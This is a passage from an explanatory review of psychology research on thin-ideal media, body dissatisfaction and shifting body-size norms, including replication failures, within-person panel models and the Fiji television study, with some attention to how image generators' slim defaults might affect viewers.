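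PsyPost's *Peer pressure trumps ‘thin’ ideals in the media* (2013) describes a later study by Ferguson's team, in which competition with peers predicted poor body image in teenage girls but television and social media use did not. Like surveys of media use, the evidence on peers doesn't establish cause, because researchers don't assign girls their friends and a girl who dislikes her body may notice more rivalry. Peers and media are also harder to separate than they were in 2011, because friends now post many of the idealised pictures that people see.

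### How could an experiment find a false effect?

Demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess a study's aim and answer accordingly. A woman who rates her body, looks at ten bikini models and then rates her body again can easily guess what the researchers expect. If she gives a lower rating only to match that expectation, the result will be counted as harm from the images even though they didn't harm her.

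In 2002, Mills, Polivy and Herman found that participants reported feeling worse after seeing thin models when the study's aim was made obvious to them. In another of their experiments, dieters who saw idealised bodies rated their own bodies as smaller afterwards, an effect the researchers call a "thin fantasy". Participants trying to confirm the usual theory would be unlikely to report this.

Other evidence suggests that guessing the aim matters less. In *The effect of thin-ideal media on body image*, Mason (2012) gave only some participants the questionnaire before they saw the pictures, to check whether answering it first changed later answers. Most participants guessed the study's general purpose, but this didn't change how the pictures affected them. However, Mason found little effect of the pictures overall, so guessing had little to inflate. *The effect of experimental presentation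 of thin media images on body satisfaction* reports larger effects in experiments that showed different pictures to separate groups than in those that tested the same people repeatedly. If repeated questioning were the main source of the effect, the opposite would be more likely.

Publication bias can exaggerate a real effect or make chance results look like one. Suppose the true effect is *d* = 0.2, and many researchers run experiments with 50 women in each of two groups. Only about 17% of the experiments will produce a statistically significant effect in the right direction. The average effect in those experiments will be about 0.5, because with groups this small only an overestimate can reach significance. If journals published nothing else, readers would think the effect was two and a half times its real size.

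The same reasoning provides a test for publication bias. With 400 women in each group, about 80% of the experiments would be significant, and the average effect in those would be about 0.22. A meta-analyst can therefore compare small studies with large ones. If the small studies report much bigger effects, unpublished null results are a likely reason, though small studies may also use more extreme pictures or recruit more sensitive participants.

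Ferguson and colleagues also compared published studies with unpublished ones, such as dissertations, using the data from the meta-analysis *The role of the media in body image concerns among women*. A misprint in one of its tables, confirmed by its first author, made effects look larger in unpublished studies. Ferguson's team reanalyzed the data and found about equal effects in the two groups. One dissertation had much larger effects than the others, and without it the average correlation was about 0.12 in unpublished studies and 0.17 in published ones.

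The evidence of bias in this dataset depends on leaving out a single dissertation. Even if leaving it out was right, the unpublished studies found an effect about 70% as large as the published ones. Publication bias could explain part of the average effect, but these figures don't suggest it explains all of it.

Researchers can also get a false positive by measuring many outcomes and reporting only the significant ones. If a study measures 13 unrelated outcomes and the pictures affect none of them, the chance that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%.

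In the Barcelona experiment by Rabarbari and colleagues, seven of 13 outcomes became significantly worse after the women saw the thin models. The researchers reported all 13 and said that they had not corrected for the number of tests. Under a strict correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 13, only lower body satisfaction and more anxiety about being overweight remain significant. The increase in anxiety about buttocks was based on only four women, because the other 55 gave the same answer both times.

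Most experiments also measure body satisfaction within seconds or minutes of the last picture. This wouldn't create a false reaction by itself, but it makes it easier for participants to connect the pictures with the questions.

### What have the closest replications found?

There seems to be no large preregistered replication of the standard thin-ideal experiment, meaning a repeat of it that follows a plan the researchers publicly committed to in advance. There also seems to be no registered report on the question, meaning a study that a journal accepts based on its plan, before the results are known. Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychology studies, failed to replicate *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments* (Devine, Germain and colleagues, 2022), but that experiment was about judging the size of other people's bodies.

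*Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception* (2018) probably comes closest to a direct replication, with two almost identical experiments. In the first, 90 women aged 18 to 25 spent 15 minutes on a memory task that used photographs of other women. One group saw women of normal weight, and the other two saw the same women digitally altered to look underweight or overweight. The second experiment repeated this with 96 women who were already unhappy with their bodies.

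In both experiments, women were more satisfied with their own size after seeing normal or overweight bodies than after seeing underweight ones. This result was only just significant in the first experiment (*p* = 0.046) but stronger in the second (*p* = 0.004). The comparison is more relevant to image generators than most because the pictures differed only in body size. The same team ran both experiments, so an independent replication would still be valuable.

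A later study, reported in PsyPost's *Repeatedly viewing underweight women doesn't alter women's body satisfaction* (2020), found no change in body satisfaction among women who repeatedly viewed underweight or overweight bodies over a week. Their view of their own size, the preregistered main outcome, didn't change either. However, women who had seen underweight bodies tended to design a thinner figure when asked to create their ideal body on a computer. The study gives some reason to doubt that the immediate drop in satisfaction builds up with repetition, at least over a week.

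In *Self-Esteem, But Not Age, Moderates the Influence of Viewing Social Media*, Price, Pink and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment and disguised its purpose. They told 690 women aged 18 to 60 that it was about personality and memory, and included a memory test to make this believable. Each woman saw ten Instagram pictures of either thin women, average women, holiday scenery or stationery. Body image scores fell after the pictures of thin women compared with the other sets.

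This study provides some of the best evidence that the immediate effect is real. The sample was large, most of the women were overweight or obese, and they were much older on average than the students usually recruited. The cover story should have weakened any demand characteristics but can't have removed them, because all the women rated their bodies before and after seeing the pictures.

Jackson and colleagues found no average effect on body dissatisfaction when they randomly assigned 205 women in China to see pictures of thin peers passing the "A4 challenge", thin peers who weren't doing it, or average-sized peers. The challenge is a social media trend in which a woman shows that her waist is narrower than an upright sheet of A4 paper. With about 68 women in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as those found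 in some of the student experiments.

### The same pictures in a laboratory and on Instagram

In *What is the impact of viewing social media style images*, Knight and Preston (2025) argue that the setting matters. In their first experiment, 96 women in a laboratory looked at six pictures of slim women in gym clothes. Each picture appeared six times, for two seconds each time, and participants had to press a key when one appeared twice in a row. Their body satisfaction didn't change. In the second experiment, 134 other women spent five minutes on their own phones browsing an Instagram profile with the same kinds of pictures. Knight and Preston report that these women's body satisfaction fell significantly (*p* = 0.003).

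The Instagram result does not fit the printed averages, which fell by only 0.03 points, from 49.35 before viewing to 49.32 afterwards. The standard deviation was above 20 both times and rose by more than 2.5 points, so individual changes must have varied far too much for so small an average fall to be significant with 134 women. The averages or the test may contain an error, or the two may not cover exactly the same women.

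Even if satisfaction did fall, the app may not have caused it. The women on Instagram looked at the pictures for five minutes, compared with just over one in the laboratory, and had no memory task to distract them. Knight and Preston didn't randomly assign women to the laboratory or the app, and neither experiment included a group that saw pictures without bodies. Participants also knew the research was about how social media affects people's experience of their bodies.

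The samples were also small for the experiments' other purpose, comparing selfies with pictures taken from other angles. The paper gives the planned statistical power, the chance of detecting the expected effect, as 0.08. If that is a misprint for the usual 0.8, comparing three groups would have required more than 900 women instead of 96.

People may still react differently on Instagram. They may see the people there as peers, and a familiar app may remind them of earlier comparisons. A better test would randomly assign women from the same group to a laboratory screen or the app, show them either bodies or scenery, and keep the viewing time equal.

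### Does the effect persist across different methods?

The average effect has appeared for decades, with both magazine photographs and Instagram posts, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But the experiments could still share a bias, because averaging 50 studies whose aims are obvious to participants makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Experiments that use different kinds of measure are more helpful. *Automatic social comparison* (2018) used a word-recognition task, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire. In such tasks, recognising negative words faster suggests that negative thoughts come to mind more easily. Negative thoughts came to mind more easily for women after they saw thin models while doing a mentally demanding task. However, the comparison group saw fashion accessories, so the women may have been reacting to the models' attractiveness rather than their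 thinness.

Frederick, Daniels and colleagues (2017) responded to Ferguson in *Exposure to thin-ideal media affect most, but not all, women* by asking women directly how pictures had affected them. In two samples of 656 and 770 women, 50–56% said that fashion or bikini models had made them feel worse about their overall appearance, while 1–6% reported negative effects from the control pictures. When women answered in their own words, about a third explicitly described a negative effect.

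These results are compatible with a small average effect, since only some of the women reacted. But asking a woman whether a picture made her feel worse makes the aim of the study obvious, and people are often wrong about what caused their feelings. The share of women who described harm in their own words, a third, is probably a better estimate than the half who reported it on a scale.

### Are some viewers more vulnerable?

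Both Ferguson and many of his critics think that an average can hide a vulnerable group, and the meta-analyses support this. Jackson and colleagues cite Ferguson's correlations and a meta-analysis by Hausenblas and colleagues, which found an effect of 0.34 in at-risk participants and roughly zero in others. According to a 2026 review, *Association of Body Image, Body Weight and Social Media Use*, appearance comparison is particularly important for people with existing body concerns or a higher BMI.

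Individual experiments are less consistent. In the Chinese experiment, women with more lasting body dissatisfaction felt worse after seeing the A4 challenge, even after the analysis adjusted for how they felt beforehand. This didn't happen among women who saw thin peers without the challenge. If thin bodies were the trigger, dissatisfied women should have reacted to both sets of pictures. They may have reacted instead to the idea of a test they would fail. The groups also may not really have differed, since a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another can easily arise by chance.

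Price and colleagues expected pictures of thin women to be worse for women with low self-esteem, but they weren't. Self-esteem made a difference only after pictures of average-size women, which improved body image more in women with lower self-esteem. Age and five other traits, including perfectionism and the tendency to compare oneself with others, made no difference. If none of these seven traits mattered, there would still be about a 23% chance of at least one result as strong as the one for self-esteem (*p* = 0.036). The study didn't test lasting body dissatisfaction, so it doesn't contradict the main claim about vulnerability.

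One proposed reason for vulnerability is that women who are dissatisfied with their bodies pay more attention to thin ones. *No association between body dissatisfaction and attentional bias towards lower-weight bodies* did not replicate that link, despite using more realistic bodies than earlier studies. In an experiment that Ferguson and colleagues describe, even thin vases had more influence on dissatisfied women. If that result is reliable, these women may be sensitive to anything that reminds them of size, and changing the people in pictures would remove only some of the triggers.

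Viewers' vulnerability may also depend on their media literacy. *Does media literacy mitigate risk* (2016) found that traits such as internalisation of the thin ideal had less influence on the reactions of adolescent girls who were more critical of the media.

Existing body dissatisfaction is still the best-supported sign of vulnerability, but most of that support comes from meta-analyses that share studies. Researchers could test it more convincingly by measuring lasting dissatisfaction weeks before the experiment, so that the questions don't reveal its purpose, and by predicting which women will react.

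### Do laboratory experiments understate daily exposure?

Participants view images in a laboratory for a few minutes, after years of seeing advertising and social media. They may already have seen so many thin models that ten more make hardly any difference. If so, the experiments would understate the total effect of the media.

Ferguson and colleagues reply that surveys should then find a larger effect, because they compare people who see a lot of media with people who see less. Differences in media use account for less than 3% of the variation in body dissatisfaction. This reply holds only if people vary widely in how many idealised bodies they see. If nearly everyone sees a lot of them, surveys will also miss most of the total effect. Inaccurate reports of media use would usually weaken the correlation too.

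Laboratory experiments could also overstate daily effects, because participants have to look at pictures they might otherwise scroll past. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Stephen Want and colleagues with 116 Canadian students, which suggested that thin images affect only viewers who pay attention to them. *Automatic social comparison* suggests otherwise, since the negative thoughts it measured came more easily when women were mentally busy. It is therefore unclear whether a distracted viewer at home reacts more weakly or more strongly than a participant in the laboratory.

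### Can a small effect matter?

Ferguson and colleagues regard correlations below 0.2 as too small to matter in practice. That cut-off is a convention, and other researchers can reasonably argue that a small change across a whole population may affect many people.

Suppose a woman counts as severely dissatisfied if she scores at least one standard deviation worse than the current average. If scores follow a bell curve, this describes about 16% of women. If every woman's satisfaction then fell by 0.31 standard deviations, the average effect in social media experiments, the share would rise to about 25%. With Ferguson's smaller estimate of 0.14, it would rise to about 19%, an increase that would still be a serious public health problem.

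However, the calculation assumes that the fall lasts and affects everyone equally, and the experiments don't establish either. The calculation also assumes that the pictures are something new, but most women already see many thin bodies, so a few more might have much less effect.

### Where do the two sides disagree?

Both sides accept that the average effect is small, that women differ in how they react, and that peers and families also influence body image. They disagree about whether a small drop in satisfaction just after viewing is good evidence that the media causes lasting dissatisfaction in enough people to justify concern. Ferguson thinks the drop is partly a product of the methods and too small to support that conclusion. Researchers on the other side think it is one brief part of a process that continues for years. More short experiments could show how much of the drop is real,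 but finding out whether it lasts requires studies that follow people for longer.

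## Does seeing many thin bodies change what looks normal?

Most of the experiments so far measured how women felt after seeing a few thin or very toned models. A generator's default could also change people's idea of how big an ordinary person is. Many of its pictures show everyday people, such as a nurse, a commuter or a parent at a school gate, who happen to be slim. One such picture would probably upset nobody, but thousands of them could make someone of average size start to look fat. To test this, researchers vary the mix of bodies that people see and then ask them to judge the size of other bodies.

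### Adaptation and concept change

Looking at thin bodies can make other bodies look larger, an effect known as body-size adaptation. It is similar to the waterfall illusion, in which still objects seem to drift upwards after someone has stared at falling water. *Body Image Distortion and Exposure to Extreme Body Types* describes several experiments in which people looked at artificially thinned bodies and then saw unaltered bodies as wider than they were.

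Prevalence-induced concept change is a shift in where people draw the line between two categories as one becomes more common. In an example from Clearer Thinking, someone who starts meeting many people with bright red hair may begin to call auburn hair brown, even though it looks the same as before. Levari and colleagues showed this shift in 2018 with coloured dots. As the share of purple dots rose from 50% to 96%, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Moral judgements shifted in the same way, and a change in eyesight can't explain that.

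Both mechanisms imply that if thin bodies become more common, people should become more likely to call an average body overweight.

### A week of thinner or larger bodies

The week-long experiment that found no change in women's body satisfaction did find a change in how they judged other women. In *Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception*, Bould, Noonan and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 93 women aged 18 to 30 to three groups. All three saw pictures of the same eight women, altered to look underweight for one group, overweight for another and neither for the third. For five minutes twice a day, participants said whether each picture showed the same woman as the one before, and each participant saw about 1,900 pictures in total. The alterations were mild, and only about half of an earlier group of raters had called the "underweight" pictures underweight.

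At the end of the week, the women classified 90 pictures of other women. Compared with the middle group, those who had seen underweight women called about six fewer pictures underweight and six more overweight. Those who had seen overweight women called about seven more underweight and six fewer overweight. Bould and colleagues suggest that adaptation caused this. On one account, some brain cells respond more to thin bodies and others to fat ones, and a body looks normal when both respond equally. After someone sees many thin bodies, both would respond equally to a thinner body than before.

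The women's ratings of their own size and their satisfaction with it didn't shift in the same way, though the satisfaction result is imprecise. Compared with the middle group, the underweight pictures could have lowered satisfaction by as much as 0.56 points on the ten-point scale or raised it by as much as 0.88. A fall of 0.56 points is about 0.28 standard deviations, so the experiment can't rule out an effect almost as large as the average in social media experiments.

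The participants also adjusted a computer avatar to show their own size. Women who had seen overweight bodies made an avatar about 1.4 BMI points heavier than the middle group's, while those who had seen underweight bodies made one about the same size as the middle group's. The researchers had expected seeing larger women to make participants feel smaller. They suggest that adaptation changed how the avatar looked. If it seemed too thin after a week of overweight pictures, a woman would have to enlarge it to match an unchanged idea of her own body.

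The same distortion could explain why women who had seen underweight pictures designed a thinner ideal body. Even if a woman's ideal hadn't changed, she would slim down an avatar that looked too fat to her. Bould and colleagues treat the result as a real change in the ideal, but the evidence weakened after adjustment for factors such as BMI and media use (*p* rose from 0.03 to 0.10).

The team's earlier paper, *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception*, found that seeing larger women did make participants more satisfied with their size. Timing may explain the difference. In those experiments, women rated themselves right after doing the task and looking in a full-length mirror. In the week-long study, a third of the participants had last seen the pictures more than six hours before rating themselves.

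The earlier experiments also suggest that pictures of thin bodies affect viewers less than pictures of larger bodies. Among women who already disliked their bodies, average satisfaction rose from 4.20 to 5.25 after overweight pictures, but only from 3.72 to 3.81 after underweight ones. The researchers attribute this to the underweight pictures resembling what these women already saw in the media. If so, a few more thin bodies from image generators might change little, while a more varied default could have a noticeable effect.

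### What happens when thin bodies become more common?

Each of Bould's groups saw only one type of body, whereas people normally see a mix. Devine and colleagues tested a gradual change in the mix. In their study, 419 women aged 18 to 28 each made 800 quick judgements about whether a computer-generated body was overweight. Half the bodies shown to one group were thin throughout, while the share of thin bodies shown to the other group rose from 50% to 94% by about halfway through the task.

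As predicted, women in the group with the changing mix became more likely to call a body overweight when its BMI was 23.35, well within the normal range. They did so 11% of the time at the start and 25% of the time by the end. In the group with the constant mix, the figure rose only from 8% to 9%.

Before and after the task, each woman also picked the body most like her own and said whether it was overweight. Women who saw more thin bodies did not become more likely to call themselves overweight (*p* = 0.86), and they picked a slightly thinner body than before (*p* = 0.03). Devine and colleagues had predicted that these women would become more likely to call themselves overweight and would pick a heavier body. The avatar problem might again explain the thinner choice, because if all the bodies on the screen looked larger, a thinner one would seem the best match.

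In an unplanned analysis, women whose judgements of others shifted most were also more likely to start calling their own bodies overweight (*p* = 0.025). This could mean that some women are more vulnerable, but Devine and colleagues say the result needs replication. None of their questionnaires, including one on eating-disorder symptoms, predicted whose judgements would shift.

### Why did the replication fail?

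In 2024, Clearer Thinking repeated the experiment with 201 women. The main statistic, an interaction, measures whether the link between a body's size and the odds of a woman calling it overweight changed differently over time in the two groups. It was 3.85 in the original experiment and 0.53 in the replication (95% interval −0.38 to 1.43).

Clearer Thinking does not consider this strong evidence against concept change, because of how the original experiment defined "thin". The cut-off was a BMI of 19.79, so every body from 21.55 upwards counted as "overweight". Almost nobody called the bodies near this cut-off overweight. The bodies people disagreed about had BMIs of roughly 23 to 32, so they were in the half that became rare. In the last 200 trials, a woman in the group with the changing mix had about a one-in-three chance of seeing the body with a BMI of 23.35 at all. The original figure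 of 25% comes from just 80 judgements.

The small number of judgements can't be the whole explanation, since 3.85 is well outside the replication's interval. But Clearer Thinking also found that noise from the largest bodies, which appeared rarely, distorted the statistical model, so the simple percentages may be more informative. The table shows how often women called each ambiguous body overweight in the last 200 trials.

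| BMI of the body | Original: more thin bodies | Original: constant mix | Replication: more thin bodies | Replication: constant mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.35 | 25% | 10% | 16% | 11% |
| 25.37 | 28% | 22% | 34% | 25% |
| 27.37 | 44% | 35% | 43% | 36% |
| 29.57 | 54% | 52% | 69% | 53% |
| 31.84 | 61% | 57% | 60% | 59% |

In both studies, women who had seen more thin bodies were more likely to call each of these five bodies overweight. The gap averages 7.4 percentage points in the original and 7.6 in the replication, so the results are much more alike than they appear from the main statistics. But the replication's figure is based on only 204 judgements from the group whose mix of bodies changed, and some of the gap may have existed before the change. Clearer Thinking recommends a new experiment with the cut-off at 31.84, so that the ambiguous bodies appear often.

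Even a successful replication would be little help in estimating the size of any effect from image generators, because the study changed what people saw more drastically than any generator could. Of the 30 "overweight" bodies, 24 had a BMI above 34, and the largest had a BMI of 120. About 40% of the bodies that the constant-mix group saw were therefore very fat, and nearly all of these disappeared for the other group.

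*Changes in the Prevalence of Muscular, but Not Thin, Bodies* (Devine, Germain and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar shift for muscle in men. As muscular bodies became more common, 164 young men increasingly called average bodies non-muscular, but their judgements of who was overweight did not shift in this way. The paper concludes that men's judgements of their own bodies are also biased, unlike the main result for women. If generators do show men as muscular by default, this experiment is more relevant to those images than the one on women.

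### Attention and variety

People don't look equally at every body they see, so thin bodies could have a disproportionate influence if they attract more attention. House, Stephen and colleagues (2022) tried to test this in three preregistered experiments with 370 women, reported in *The effect of attention on body size adaptation and body dissatisfaction*. On each trial, participants saw two versions of the same woman side by side, one with 12 kg less fat than the original and one with 12 kg more. They then had to identify a letter that replaced one of the images. The letter always replaced the thinner version for half of the participants and the fatter version for the rest, which should have trained each group to attend to that body size.

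The training changed attention in only one of the six groups, women who trained on fatter bodies in a laboratory. Body dissatisfaction and the size that women considered normal did not clearly change in any group. Since most of the women didn't learn to attend to one body size, the experiments can't show what such attention would do.

House, Stephen and colleagues (2024) used a different task, which worked better. In *The effect of an odd-one-out visual search task on attentional bias*, they asked 142 women to search for a bar on screens showing eight bodies. Seven of the bodies were average, and the bar was always next to the eighth, which was thin for half of the women and fat for the others. Women who had trained on thin bodies then chose a smaller body as normal, even though most of the bodies they had seen were average. Training on fat bodies made no difference, which is hard to reconcile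 with Bould's finding that larger bodies had more effect. Body dissatisfaction didn't change in either group.

A mix of body types may still weaken adaptation. The 2022 paper cites experiments in which people saw thin and fat bodies together and had to look at one type. The after-effects were *d* = 0.42 and 0.63, compared with 1.86 and 2.15 in similar experiments that showed only one type. Slim generated people would probably also have less effect when mixed with pictures of other people.

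In *Recognizing the Beauty in Diversity*, Stein, Scheufen and Appel (2024) studied both the average body size that women consider ideal and the range of sizes they consider ideal. In two preregistered experiments, with 191 and 266 participants, body-positive social media content raised the average and widened the range. The range matters because two people can have the same average ideal but different standards. If one accepts BMIs from 20 to 22 and the other accepts BMIs from 18 to 24, both ranges centre on 21, but a woman with a BMI of 23.5 meets only the second person's standard.

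The research on body-positive posts is the most encouraging evidence that seeing varied bodies can loosen a body ideal. However, these posts present larger bodies as attractive, and a generated picture of a fat commuter may not. An ideal also differs from a norm, since someone can know how big most women are and still want to be thinner.

### Why might self-image stay the same?

Part of the answer may be what psychologists call the El Greco fallacy. El Greco painted unusually long figures, and some people blamed this on astigmatism. But if he had seen everything stretched, he would have seen his canvas stretched too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Similarly, if adaptation changed how a woman saw every body, including her own, comparing a picture with herself would not reveal the change.

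Chazelle, Guerraz and Palluel-Germain (2023), in *Mirror exposure following visual body-size adaptation does not affect own body image*, studied self-image by having 196 young French women compare pictured bodies with their own before and after looking for two minutes at a picture of a woman with a BMI of 35. The pictured body they judged to be their own size had an average BMI of 24.8 before and 27.5 after. The simplest explanation is that pictured bodies now looked thinner while the women's idea of their own size stayed the same. The shift was also 2.7 points when they compared the pictures with the actress Emma Watson instead of themselves.

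Some of the women also looked in a mirror for about 15 seconds after adapting, to test whether they would absorb a distorted view of their own reflection. Looking in the mirror made no detectable difference. The experiment had about half of its planned 374 participants. It also tested only one brief look after seeing a fat body, so repeated looks after seeing thin ones could have a different effect.

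A thinner norm could still make women unhappy without changing how large they think they are. Chazelle and colleagues speculate that adaptation could widen the gap between a woman's stable view of her own body and an ideal that gets thinner. The evidence for this is weak so far. Bould's week-long study found the change in how participants judged other people's bodies, but no drop in satisfaction with their own. House and colleagues describe another experiment in which people adapted to a body size but felt no different about their own bodies.

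A change in how viewers judge other people's bodies could matter even if their self-image stays the same. Warren and colleagues worry that missing fat bodies will increase stigma. A person who sees average women as overweight might comment on their weight or treat them worse, and body dissatisfaction could then spread through peers and parents, including to people who never saw the pictures. None of these experiments tested this, because they measured how participants classified bodies, not how they treated people. Norms can also shift too far towards larger bodies. Bould and colleagues cite studies in which people who had seen obese men judged an overweight man to be a healthy weight.

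### How long do the shifts last?

The longest direct follow-up of these effects lasted only a day. In the second of the 2018 experiments, 84 of 91 women returned after 24 hours. The groups still judged other women's size differently (*p* < 0.001), but they no longer differed in how large they thought they were themselves. They also still differed in satisfaction (*p* = 0.032), but not significantly after adjustment for age, BMI and depression symptoms (*p* = 0.080).

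D'Amour, Alexe and Harris (2022), in *Changes in the perceived size of the body*, measured the effect over a shorter period. Thirty people looked for five minutes at life-size pictures of themselves that were 20% too wide or too narrow. Eighteen minutes later, those who had seen the wide picture still thought they were wider than they really were, while the effect of the narrow one had faded. But a distorted picture of oneself may work differently from pictures of strangers, which push judgements in the opposite direction in most adaptation experiments.

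After-effects generally fade unless people see the same kind of body again. People may see such bodies again in daily life, but they also see real people, whose bodies would push their idea of normal back towards the population average. In PsyPost's *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization* (2022), Devine suggested that women's idea of an average body may be getting larger as Western populations get heavier, but called it "a big inferential leap" to explain such a broad social change by this mechanism.

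The German survey *Body image perceptions and symptoms of disturbed eating behavior* shows that people can misjudge normal body size outside the laboratory. Students aged 11 to 17 thought the average young woman had a BMI of about 20, when the true figure was 22.4. Thin bodies in the media could explain this, but so could thinner, younger classmates. To separate these causes, researchers need to study places where access to media differs for reasons unrelated to body image, as in studies of television in Nicaragua.

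## Does exposure change body image or eating over months and years?

In the laboratory, women usually report slightly lower body satisfaction within minutes of seeing pictures of thin models. Only one experiment seems to have tested whether more than a year of such pictures has a lasting effect. *Exposure to Media-Portrayed Thin-Ideal Images Adversely Affects Vulnerable Girls* (Stice, Spangler and Agras, 2001) randomly assigned 219 girls aged 13 to 17 to receive either a 15-month subscription to a fashion magazine or no subscription. On average, the magazine had no detectable effect on body dissatisfaction, internalisation of the thin ideal, dieting, negative mood or bulimic symptoms.

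A trial of this size could have missed a small effect. If the groups were equal in size and were compared only at the end, the trial had about a 63% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, the average in social media experiments, and a 32% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Adjusting for the girls' starting scores would have improved those chances.

The girls without a subscription also saw plenty of thin women. They could watch television and films, buy other magazines, or borrow the same magazine from a friend. The trial therefore tested the effect of one more source of idealised bodies on girls who already saw many. It can't show how they would have felt if they had grown up seeing hardly any.

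The magazine did seem to harm girls who started with more body dissatisfaction, more pressure to be thin or less support from family and friends. This fits the laboratory evidence that dissatisfied women react more strongly. It also fits the lack of an average effect. If a fifth of the girls got worse by half a standard deviation and the rest didn't change, the average effect would be only 0.1 standard deviations, which a trial this small would miss about nine times in ten.

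But the subgroup result is much less certain than the main one. Three traits and five outcomes allow 15 tests. If the magazine affected nobody and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 54%. A new trial that specified the vulnerable group in advance could settle the question, but nobody seems to have run one.

### Following the same girls for years

Most of the other long-term evidence comes from surveys. *Don't feel comfortable in your own skin?* (Vlasak, Barth and Augner, 2025) pooled 18 studies with 24,384 participants and found a correlation of 0.14 between social media use and body dissatisfaction, so social media use accounts for about 2% of the variation in dissatisfaction. Panel studies, which survey the same people at least twice, can also test whether media use predicts later changes in body image or eating.

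Harrison and Hefner (2006), in *Media Exposure, Current and Future Body Ideals, and Disordered Eating*, surveyed 257 preadolescent girls twice, a year apart. Girls who watched more television at the start had more disordered eating a year later, after adjustment for their starting level, age, race and perceived body size. They also had a thinner ideal for their adult bodies. Neither television nor magazines predicted a thinner ideal for their current bodies. Perhaps the girls saw actresses as a guide to how they should look when they grew up, but did not yet compare themselves with them.

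Another American team followed adolescents for five years. Girls who read magazine articles about dieting most often had three times the odds of later using extreme weight-control methods, such as vomiting or laxatives, compared with girls who never read them. The researchers found no such link in boys. However, girls who already planned to diet had more reason to read the articles, and the articles contain advice as well as pictures.

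Early panel studies of social media found smaller links. *Adolescents' Social Network Site Use, Peer Appearance-Related Feedback, and Body Dissatisfaction* followed 604 adolescents. Those whose use was one standard deviation higher at the first survey were about 0.10 standard deviations more dissatisfied at the second, after adjusting for earlier dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction did not significantly predict later use. In an abstract for the *ANZAED 2021 Hybrid Conference*, Jarman, Marques and colleagues described surveying 1,911 adolescents three times in a year. Higher use predicted more internalisation and more comparison, which in turn predicted lower body satisfaction, consistent with the Tripartite Influence Model.

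### Separating people from changes

In all of these panels, lasting differences between people can look like effects of exposure. Suppose Anna spends an hour a day looking at pictures on social media and scores 10 for body dissatisfaction at every survey, while Beth spends three hours and always scores 16. The heavier user is more dissatisfied, but neither girl has changed, so we can't tell from their answers what would happen if Beth cut her use to an hour. An anxious temperament or critical parents could explain both Beth's habits and her dissatisfaction.

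Adjusting for the first score removes only part of this problem, because one questionnaire is an imperfect measure of how a girl usually feels. If Beth usually scores 16 but scored 13 on a good day at the first survey, her return to 16 at the second would look like an effect of her heavy use.

Newer studies try to solve this with at least three surveys and a statistical model that estimates each person's usual level. The model then works only with departures from that level:

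(later dissatisfaction, relative to her usual) = *a* × (earlier dissatisfaction, relative to her usual) + *b* × (earlier use, relative to her usual) + error

If *b* is above zero, girls tend to become more dissatisfied than usual after using social media more than usual. Stable traits such as temperament can't produce this result, since they are part of each girl's usual levels of use and dissatisfaction.

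*Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media* (Kvardova, Machackova and colleagues, 2025) applied such a model to 2,500 Czech adolescents aged 11 to 16. It measured activities related to body ideals, including browsing and posting, three times, six months apart. Adolescents who did more of these activities than others tended to be more dissatisfied with their bodies. But when someone did more than usual, they were not more dissatisfied than usual six months later. Neither internalisation nor comparison linked the activities to dissatisfaction, and the results for girls and boys did not differ significantly.

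Steinsbekk and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of social media use on appearance self-esteem*, used the same kind of model and did find an effect. When girls responded more than usual to other people's posts at age 10 or 12, they felt worse about their looks two years later. Boys showed no such effect, and posting about oneself made no difference for either sex. The girls' feelings about their looks didn't predict their later social media use, which counts against the idea that unhappy girls simply seek out more of it.

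The two studies may disagree because the Norwegian children were younger or the questionnaires covered different activities. Only 1,102 of the Czech adolescents (44%) completed the third survey, so the study could also have missed effects in those who dropped out. A third study, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Online And Offline Appearance Concerns During Early-To-Middle Adolescence*, is closer to the Czech result. Adolescents who spent more time on social media were more preoccupied with how they looked online, but when an individual adolescent's time on social media changed, their preoccupation did not tend to change with it.

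Within-person models also have limits. They can miss an effect that fades in a week if the surveys are six months apart. They can't detect harm from exposure that never varies. If Beth has seen the same number of thin bodies every day since she was ten, the model counts any resulting dissatisfaction as part of her usual level. The models also don't control for causes that change over time. A girl who starts puberty, changes school or goes through a break-up may use social media more and like her body less, without either causing the other.

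### Television in Fiji

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to how they feel about their bodies. The best-known example in this field is the arrival of television in Nadroga, a province of Fiji, in 1995. Fijians traditionally admired large bodies and encouraged hearty appetites, and by the mid-1990s the country had only one reported case of anorexia.

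Anne Becker and colleagues (2002) surveyed 63 ethnic Fijian girls at two secondary schools within a month of television's arrival. Three years later they surveyed 65 other girls in the same school years. Both groups had an average age of about 17 and similar BMIs.

| | 1995 (63 girls) | 1998 (65 girls) |
|---|---|---|
| High score on a test of eating attitudes | 12.7% | 29.2% |
| Had made themselves vomit to control weight | 0% | 11.3% |
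| Binge eating | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Television at home | 41.3% | 70.8% |

The increases in high scores and vomiting were statistically significant, but the samples were small. The 95% interval for the rise in high scores runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points, and the vomiting result is based on seven girls. Binge eating did not rise. No girl in either group was thin enough to suggest anorexia, and the researchers did not diagnose eating disorders.

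By 1998, 74% of the girls felt too big or fat at least sometimes, and 69% had dieted to lose weight. Becker's team had not asked these questions in 1995, although earlier fieldwork suggested that dieting had been rare. Of 30 girls the team interviewed at length, 77% said television had influenced their body image, and many wanted to look more like Western characters. These interviews make the explanation more believable, but the team deliberately chose girls with a range of eating problems and viewing habits, so the 77% figure doesn't apply to Fijian girls in general.

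The study had no control group, such as girls in a similar province still without television. Fiji was also moving from subsistence farming to a cash economy, and young people were under growing pressure to earn wages. Some girls told the researchers that losing weight would help them find a job. Any of these changes alone could have affected eating. Girls with a television at home were more likely to have high scores, but after adjustment for the survey year, the odds ratio was 2.86 with an interval from 0.97 to 8.44, which just includes 1, the value for no difference.

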